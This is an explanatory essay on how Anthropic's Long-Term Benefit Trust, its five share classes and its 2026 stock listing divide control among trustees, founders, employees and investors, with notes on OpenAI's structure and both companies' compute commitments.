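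People who care more about the mission than about investors can draw the opposite worry from the same record. If foundations have lasted for decades because they rarely had to sacrifice profit, their example gives no reason to think that an AI company's guardians would sacrifice it. The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued this about OpenAI in 2023, writing that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" in a business that needs so much cash. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir expect directors who represent the public to be "largely symbolic," because they have no shareholders or money behind them.

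Ben & Jerry's may have had this problem before 2021. Its independent directors at times considered suing Unilever but did not, perhaps because they were weak or because they got enough of what they wanted by negotiating. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians can fail in this way. They think it is the more likely failure at OpenAI for now, partly because its directors can steer the Foundation's growing wealth to causes they favor.

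Guardians can do too much or too little because nobody can reliably hold them to the mission. But a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Letting investors dismiss the guardians makes a reckless board less dangerous, but it also gives a conscientious board more reason to back down. Fried and Reiter accept this drawback and still prefer to give investors that power.

They also doubt how much even a brave guardian could achieve at a single AI company, since competitors would rush to take up whatever the company abandoned. That is a serious objection to stopping a whole line of research that rivals can copy, but a weaker one to delaying a single unsafe model, because the guardian can still prevent the harm that its own company would have caused.

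## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock listing

Anthropic wanted overseers whom investors could dismiss only with great difficulty. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. The company then asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design, and in mid-2023 it replaced the committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example for others.

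### How the trust works

Most trusts exist for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic chose a purpose trust, which Delaware also allows and which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company strikes the balance the law requires of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's trustees to clash with investors less often than OpenAI's Foundation, because the Foundation has only its mission to serve.

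Morley and colleagues explain that because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public has no such right. The trust isn't a charity, so no attorney general supervises it the way Delaware's and California's supervise OpenAI's Foundation.

The trust has seats for five voting trustees, who hold no stock in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees elect new members themselves, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly decide whether to keep them. Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid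 work whose cost far exceeds its value to the trust.

The trust elects and removes some of the company's directors through its Class T stock. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business. They could, for instance, make sure managers have good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor gets to market first.

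### Notice without a veto

Anthropic must give the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. These include a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch that quotes the company's founding document. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, also lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. The trustees could use those five days to urge their directors to vote against the deal, or to replace directors who refused.

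Accounts differ on whether the trust can also veto decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Fried and Reiter write that it cannot veto mergers or a change of mission, though one table in their paper lists a veto over mission changes.

The trust can block changes to its own rights. Anthropic also needs the trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the board is growing and the trust will elect at least half of the new members. On other matters the trustees can act only through the directors they elect, who can vote down a proposal if they have a majority.

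Under earlier versions of the certificate, a majority of directors could not make some decisions without the approval of either a director elected by investors or 61% of the board. Three directors out of five make up 60%, and four out of seven make up 57%, so the trust's directors could block such a decision but could not pass one on their own. loops reports that the certificate no longer contained this rule after a September 2026 amendment. An unpublished agreement with investors may still give their director similar powers.

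### Seats, delays and vacancies

Anthropic's fundraising gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board two and a half years early. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The last stage was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust reached that stage in November 2024. Selling stock usually weakens whoever controls a company, but here it strengthened the trust. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

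The trust was slow to fill its seats. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined the board in May 2025, six months after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors. By April 2026 the board also included Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft executive.

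It is unclear who held the trust's fourth seat. Fried and Reiter say it was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, and that ordinary stockholders elected Liddell. loops says the reverse, but inferred Liddell's position by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, an executive whom the trust oversees held one of the trust's seats.

Kreps left in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. By either account, the trust then had three of the six remaining directors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties on the board, so for several months before the listing the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

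The trust has also had vacancies among its own trustees.

| Trustee | Background | Announced | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a charity | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
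| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

On these dates, the trust never had all five trustees at once between Matheny's departure and late October 2026, when it had four.

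Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee on January 21. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left that August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient toward Anthropic as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a ban on owning stock doesn't remove that reason.

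Bernanke joined in July, and Anthropic (2026) emphasized his experience of how economies react to disruption. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The table supports his view, since Christiano, the only professional AI safety researcher to have been a trustee, left in 2024. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. The present trustees know a lot about public institutions, national security and economics, which all matter at such a powerful company, but they may have to rely more on Anthropic's own staff to judge whether a model is dangerous.

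### Who could have ended the trust

Before the listing, two documents mattered most to anyone who wanted to weaken or end the trust. The certificate of incorporation, available from the state of Delaware, defined the rights of the Class T stock. The trust agreement, still unpublished in early October 2026, set the rules for the trustees.

| Change | Governing document | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
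| Rewrite the rights of Class T stock | Certificate | 75% of the board and a large majority of stockholders; another clause seems to require the trust's consent too |
| Convert Class T stock into ordinary stock | Certificate | The trust and large majorities of several classes of stock |
| Change the trust itself | Trust agreement | The trustees and the stockholders together, or a large enough majority of stockholders alone |

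According to the 2024 post, the first of these changes required either 75% of all votes until November 2025 or a simple majority of each of three groups: the founders' voting stock, the preferred stock from the first major funding round, and all other voting preferred stock. After that date, it required either 85% of all votes or a combination of 75% of the founders' stock, half of the first-round stock and 75% of the other preferred stock. Neither route counted nonvoting stock, and the overall percentages also excluded the trust's own shares.

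The founders could block the second route, which needed 75% of their stock, and could nearly block the first, which needed an 85% majority. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that each of the seven founders owned about $7 billion of a company worth $380 billion, or about 13% in total. Blocking an 85% majority takes more than 15% of the votes, which the founders would have held on their own if about a seventh of the company's stock carried no vote.

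The board requirement gave the trust further protection. On a board of seven, 75% is six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. The trustees could apparently have replaced directors who were about to agree.

It would therefore have been very hard to take away the trust's power by changing the certificate. After reading a later version of the certificate, loops concluded that nothing in it let other stockholders override the trust, and that any such power must come from the trust agreement. That is consistent with the lawyers' account. With enough votes, stockholders could presumably have changed who the trustees were or how they could use the Class T stock, without changing the stock itself.

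The majority required for that is less certain. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement and the certificate used the same amendment procedures, so the 85% figure may have applied to both. But Fried and Reiter, who had the company's 2026 certificate, described the required majority as unspecified. Another unpublished contract, the voting agreement, may also have limited whom the trust could elect.

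Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these rules applied before the listing, when the company created special voting shares for its founders and employees.

### Is the trust weak or workable?

Anthropic calls the stockholders' power to change the trust a "failsafe." Critics say the trust therefore has power only as long as enough stockholders tolerate it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this worry before the percentages were public, along with the possibility that stockholders could use their right to "enforce" the trust to control it.

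The 2024 post shared both concerns, but its author later softened this view. In a comment below the forum copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, the author passed on an outsider's explanation, which the author had not verified, that the enforcement right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. The author had also tentatively come to think the voting thresholds were reasonable, but still asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it.

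Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and consider it a strength, because Anthropic's trustees know that investors could remove them for doing something extreme and so are less likely to act as the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger. Most investors would not strongly object to caution then, and the rest might fear public criticism or government action.

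That reassurance is weakest when the trust would matter most, because trustees and investors would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. If the trustees wanted to hold back a model after early, ambiguous test results, investors who found the evidence weak would see the decision as the kind of unreasonable behavior that the switch is meant to stop.

Investors would still have needed a very large majority to dismiss the trustees. If the 85% rule applied to the trust agreement, they could hardly have reached that majority without some of the founders' votes. So before the listing, the trust was fairly safe from investors acting alone, but less safe if the founders joined them.

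### What the trust has done

The trust has elected directors and chosen new trustees. It also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish a new report every year.

The trustees also advise the board, though it does not have to follow their advice. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board must consult them before it changes the company's main safety policy. They receive reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it.

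#### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy had committed the company to pause work on a model that could be dangerous. In February 2026 the company said it would no longer pause if a competitor had already released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. No investor is known to have demanded the change, although Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier and would need much more.

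The case for the change is that a pause achieves little if people can get the same abilities from a less careful company, which would also gain customers and influence. The case against it is that a promise to pause matters most during a race, and no company would have to stop if each could continue because another had gone ahead.

The board had to consult the trustees before making this change. If it did, they heard about the plan in advance and had a chance to object. The trust had only three trustees at the time, and Cuéllar had joined five weeks earlier.

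The trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board for 15 months, so it was in a strong position to resist the change. Kreps and Hastings were still directors in April, so the trust had not removed either of them. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have disliked it but thought it wasn't worth opposing.

#### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for securing their own software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Trustees reportedly had a role in the decision. The caution seems to have been justified, since the research group Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic presumably lost some sales by waiting until June to release a model of the same class, with added safeguards, to the public.

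The restriction is better evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay than that the trust could impose one, because management supported it and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. A harder test would come if management wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to hold it back.

#### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change to the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

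Anthropic had been answering this kind of criticism since 2023. In its account of the trust, it argued that it can't do useful safety research without leading models, and that it must succeed commercially to push competitors toward safer practices. It took a similar position in its listing documents. Mowshowitz reads them as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads them as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

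The two sides therefore agree that Anthropic is trying to build self-improving AI, but disagree about whether the world is safer if Anthropic builds it first.

#### Has the trust ever opposed anyone?

The trust has had no publicly known fight with Anthropic's management or investors. Fried and Reiter suggest several possible reasons for this, including the company's youth, the people involved and the threat of dismissal, but say they don't know which is right.

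The trustees may agree with management. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees partly for their understanding of AI's risks and benefits, and the company takes part in discussions about each new one. People chosen this way may well share Anthropic's belief that a careful company should stay at the front of the field. If so, they have had little reason to oppose the company, and their record doesn't show whether they would win a dispute with it.

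The trust's empty board seat is weak evidence that the trustees were not preparing for a fight with management. If they had expected one, they would have had good reason to replace Kreps quickly. They left the seat empty for more than four months while the chief executive held the tie-breaking vote, although they may have struggled to find a suitable director.

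## The share classes in Anthropic's plan to go public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public. The trust would still elect most of the board, and the seven founders would control almost every other stockholder vote, so public investors would have very little say despite supplying a great deal of money. The listing went ahead in November on essentially those terms.

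### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes, and the public can buy only Class A. The table combines information from the company's filing and from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
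| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with an exception for one of them | None |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors | None |
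| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock has no vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint the whole board. A partner such as Google can therefore own a large part of Anthropic without any say in elections. If the partner sells the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

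Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock. It received 846.8 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund shares in the company's profits but, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, gets no power over the board from its stock.

### How one share keeps 50.1% of the votes

An ordinary supervoting share has a fixed number of votes, so its weight falls as the company sells more stock. The Class F share has a fixed percentage instead, and its number of votes rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock:

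Class F votes = (0.501 / 0.499) × all other general votes

Class F's votes increase with those of other stockholders, so the public's votes can never exceed 49.9% of the total, however many shares it buys. If other stockholders have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, Class F has about 11.04 billion. The filing warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

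The founders decide among themselves how to vote the Class F share. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a board candidate and 40% oppose, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the public's choice wins.

A deadlock among the founders would therefore give outside investors power they normally lack. If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side has at least four votes, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a choice among several candidates. If one founder left, the remaining six could split evenly. Three founders who were losing an argument might then prefer to let the investors settle it.

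### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, it had roughly 16.9 billion shares. The founders together held 1.68 billion, or about 10%, and would keep about 2% after fulfilling their pledges.

The next table compares Class F with ordinary ten-vote shares, assuming that everyone else would have one vote a share.

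| | Founders' part of the company | Their votes with ten-vote shares | Votes from Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the filing | 10% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 2% | 16.9% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 50.1% |

The last row follows from Lichtenberg's report that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. The founders' Class A shares add a few percentage points to the 50.1%, and the founders would lose most of those points as they gave the shares away.

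Ten-vote shares would therefore have kept Anthropic's founders in control at first, but the founders would have lost that control as they gave their shares away. Mark Zuckerberg faced a similar problem at Meta and accepted limits on selling his nonvoting stock separately from his votes. Anthropic's founders avoided the problem by separating the controlling vote from their shares altogether.

At the listing price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, and would be worth about $4 billion after an 80% gift. Each founder would still have a large fortune to lose, but the seven together would bear only about 2% of the loss from a bad decision. The most reliable finding in the research on dual-class companies was that companies are worth more when insiders own more of them. Investors who take that finding seriously should worry that the pledges would reduce the founders' financial stake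 in the company, which is also why other people admire the pledges.

Founders who plan to donate their shares may reduce the pressure for profit only slightly, even though they have less to gain themselves. A founder who cares how much good his donation will do still wants the shares to be worth a lot when he gives them away, and so does a charity that has been promised them.

### Who elects the board

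Before the listing, the trust could elect four directors, ordinary stockholders elected two, and holders of preferred stock elected one. The preferred holders' director was Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to loops. After the listing, the trust still has four seats, but the founders can decide the other three. Outside investors can no longer elect a director if the founders agree on a candidate.

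The trust and the founders can each block some things the other wants. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger, so the trust's directors could vote one down on the board, and the founders could defeat it in the stockholder vote. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share and still have less than half the votes.

The trust has four board seats, a majority, but it doesn't fully control one of them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust nominates someone for the seat of the "designated" director, or tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve, and Anthropic's employees then decide by a vote. This rule probably explains why the company wrote in its filing that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and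 remove its directors.

The designated director could decide who controls the company. Suppose the trustees want to delay a powerful new model and the founders want to release it. Three of the trust's directors favor delay, but the designated director sides with the founders' three directors, so the trust loses by four votes to three. The trust could try to replace the designated director, but if the committee objected and the employees supported the director, the trust would remain in the minority.

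The rule's effect depends largely on who sits on the nominating committee. Boards usually choose their own committee members, so a trust with four loyal directors might be able to fill the committee with people who would approve its choices. The rule would then matter most when the trust had already lost the designated director's support or had left a seat empty. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company," meaning one where a person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies, although it may still choose an independent committee.

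### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The rule on the designated director supports a limited version of this, because the founders can keep a director who gives them a majority if the committee refuses the trust's choice and the employees side with the committee.

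The founders and employees cannot use this rule to remove the trust's other three directors or to dismiss a trustee. The founders also cannot use Class F to replace the trust's directors, because it votes only on the three seats the trust does not fill. The rule lets them resist the trust's choice for the designated seat but not name their own, so they need a director in that seat who agrees with them.

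They would have much more power if they could rewrite the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the present structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz could still be right in the broader sense, because the founders and the employees could be two of those parties.

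In any vote that counts the Class F share, all the other stockholders together have 49.9% of the votes, so they cannot reach even a simple majority unless the founders support them or fail to agree with one another. Before the listing, the founders were just short of being able to block a change that needed 85% of the votes, but they can now block one that needs only a simple majority.

However, the founders may not be able to force a change through. If the 85% requirement still applied and Class F counted toward it, they would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. They would hold some of those votes themselves, but most would have to come from other shareholders.

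Anthropic once described the stockholders' power over the trust as a "failsafe" against trustees who behaved unreasonably. Fried and Reiter valued this power because investors could use it to remove reckless guardians. Since the listing, outside investors can use it only if the founders also want to or cannot agree among themselves. The trust is therefore better protected from investors than before, and depends more on its relationship with the founders.

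### When the founders leave

Class F has no end date, but it disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company. Until then, those who remain keep the whole 50.1%. If three were left and a majority could decide how to vote the share, two people would control it.

If it disappeared, the Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The trust would keep its four seats, because Class T has no expiration date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* calls the arrangement a plan for long after the company's leaders leave.

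The plan also provides for a staggered board at that point, with directors' terms ending in different years. At an ordinary company, an activist investor needs at least two annual meetings to replace most of a staggered board. At Anthropic, an activist could never win a majority, because stockholders would elect only three of the seven directors. If those three terms ended in different years, the activist would need three annual meetings to win all three seats.

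Most sunset clauses, such as Twilio's, transfer a founder's power to the shareholders. Anthropic's stockholders would also gain votes when Class F ended, but the trust would gain the most power.

The change could be decades away, though. The trustees would then have to run the company for the first time, while dealing with any problems that came with the departure of most of its founders.

### The listing and its final terms

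Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, described the five share classes in essentially the same terms as the October filing, although investors had had three weeks to object to them. It proposed to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each.

The next day Anthropic increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 each, above the range (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, points out that this figure comes from the press and depends on which shares are counted. It fits the share count used above, since adding the newly issued shares to 16.9 billion gives about 18.4 billion, worth roughly $1.5 trillion at $83 each.

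The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The sale closed the following day, after the banks used their option to buy another 147 million shares. That raised the sale's total from the widely reported $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing stockholders the rest.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of nonvoting Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses. The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading.

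The founders gave up none of their Class F votes to raise this money, though the new stock reduced their stake in the company from about 9.9% to 9.2%. If their shares had carried ten votes each and every other share one, they would have had about 50.3% of the votes after the sales, and the next large sale would have ended their majority. Anthropic will probably need another large sale, since Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. It could raise all of that by selling Class A stock at the listing price without reducing Class F's percentage of the votes.

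The seven companies paid $83 for each nonvoting share, the same price the public paid for a voting share. Berkshire Hathaway had likewise paid Alphabet almost as much for nonvoting shares as for voting ones. A vote that can hardly ever change a result should not be worth much. Anthropic's Class N buyers can also sell their shares to someone who will get the vote, and most of them have business reasons to stay close to the company. So the price is weak evidence of what investors would pay for a vote that could change results.

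### Is it a good design?

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the share structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but it also gives a small group control over decisions about AI safety and acceptable uses.

Anthropic's founders can elect three of the company's seven directors, while Mark Zuckerberg can elect all of Meta's. The four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could together dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive over the founders' objections. Meta's directors could expect to lose their seats if they dismissed Zuckerberg.

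Anthropic's founders have less to lose from their own mistakes than Zuckerberg does, however, and will have much less to lose if they keep their pledges. He owns more than 13% of Meta, and its share price seems to have influenced him in 2022. Anthropic's stockholders can still sue if the founders use their control to enrich themselves. A group of stockholders who together own enough shares, about 24,000 at the listing price, can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, though that suit is hard to win.

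The other check on the founders is the trust, and some lawyers doubt that it will be independent enough. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential work is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Only one of those first trustees still serves, but trustees choose their own successors, so the founders' early influence may have persisted.

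Frazier also found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on day-to-day questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing shows who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Both could be right, since a company can name the people who may pause a release without requiring them to ask the board first. If managers can make that decision alone, the trust might learn of it too late to do more than replace a director.

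Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, made this complaint more broadly when he wrote that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery." Electing directors is a slow, indirect way to influence a decision that a company may have to make within days.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School has studied unequal voting rights and companies' promises to serve people other than their shareholders, the two halves of Anthropic's design. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, interviewed him about what would make a commitment to safety last when it is "in stark tension with profit." Tallarita is doubtful for reasons he and Lucian Bebchuk gave in a 2020 article. They argued that directors who are free to help workers or the public have little reason to, because their jobs and pay give them an incentive to please shareholders.

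With Kobi Kastiel, they later examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states that allowed directors to consider other groups' interests. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for managers and themselves, but rarely got much protection for employees or communities. This is good evidence that merely allowing directors to consider other groups changes little. It is directly relevant to public benefit corporations (PBCs), although a PBC's directors must balance those interests, while most of the directors in the study were only allowed to consider them.

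Anthropic's trust partly addresses Tallarita's argument because it changes who chooses the directors. Trustees who own no Anthropic stock choose four of them, and shareholders cannot vote those four out. That should make it easier for the four to accept lower profits, at least if they believe the trustees would support them. None of the directors in the private equity study had that protection.

But the employees who would vote on the designated director usually own stock or expect to. Their Class E shares have no claim on profits, but a delayed model could reduce the value of their other shares. OpenAI's staff had a similar stake in 2023 and had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman back, whereas Anthropic's staff could influence the board by voting.

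Employees may care about more than the value of their shares. Google's workers campaigned against military uses of AI that their managers had accepted, and many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI's dangers. If the founders wanted to release a model that the staff thought unsafe, the vote could help the trustees keep their majority.

Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei answered the doubts by saying that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, McQue reported. That may well be true of the founders, but Class F will keep them in charge of the stockholder vote for as long as enough of them stay, even if some of them change their minds.

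## What the cost of compute adds: lenders, suppliers and fixed commitments

Anthropic's founders and trustees can outvote its other investors, but their votes don't change what the company owes under its contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute. Much of the payment will be due whether or not they release another model, so suppliers and lenders may influence a decision to slow down more than shareholders do.

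### How much the companies have promised

Published figures for Anthropic's commitments differ by a factor of two because they include different obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz used the same October filing and got roughly $800 billion, probably because he also counted contracts with cloud companies.

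Anthropic then published its own total, which had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total covers purchases and leases that Anthropic has already signed, nearly all for compute, but excludes the capacity for 2028 to 2031, whose price is still uncertain.

The payments are spread over almost 20 years. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, the payments therefore average about $117 billion a year through 2030.

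Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from its November stock sales. The total, roughly $249 billion, is enough to cover the first year's payments three times over, but revenue will have to grow a great deal to cover the later ones.

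AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. It also lists $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If $110 billion of that is Anthropic's, OpenAI has promised Amazon about $138 billion. The tracker includes the maximum value of contracts that may end up smaller. The comparable total for Anthropic is the tracker's $671.5 billion, not the $900.9 billion.

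### Which payments can stop

Anthropic's listing documents set out when it can leave its largest cloud contracts. The table combines Sean's figures with those in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
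| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised to buy, it must pay the difference. Training fewer models would therefore save it almost nothing on these contracts.

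Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contracts more easily, but SpaceX can also end them on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the original deal at $1.25 billion a month. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. SpaceX owns xAI, so Anthropic will rent a large amount of compute from a competitor that could withdraw it within a few months.

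Flexible contracts also cost more. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said costs "significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. That spending helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company that wants the option to slow down must keep paying extra for short-term compute, even if it never slows down.

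Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts. OpenAI may be able to cancel many of them or hardly any.

### Stock, notes and loans

Selling new stock gives the provider the least power of any way to raise money. Stockholders can't demand their money back, and the stock Anthropic's suppliers bought in November carries no vote. Stockholders can still refuse to buy more, but that matters only if the company will soon need their money.

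Convertible notes are loans that can turn into stock. If they haven't converted by a fixed date, the holder can usually demand repayment. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through these notes from 2023 to 2025. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion remained as interest-free loans, because converting it would have taken Amazon over its 12% ownership limit. When the loans mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Anthropic could easily repay $6.2 billion today, so the loans give Amazon little leverage. OpenAI's investors had much more leverage in 2024, when they could turn $6.6 billion into debt at a company that was losing money.

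Notes like these also account for most of Anthropic's reported loss of about $81 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to the rising value of Anthropic's stock, which made the notes convertible into it more valuable, and that increase counted as a loss. That loss used no cash and gave no lender a reason to step in.

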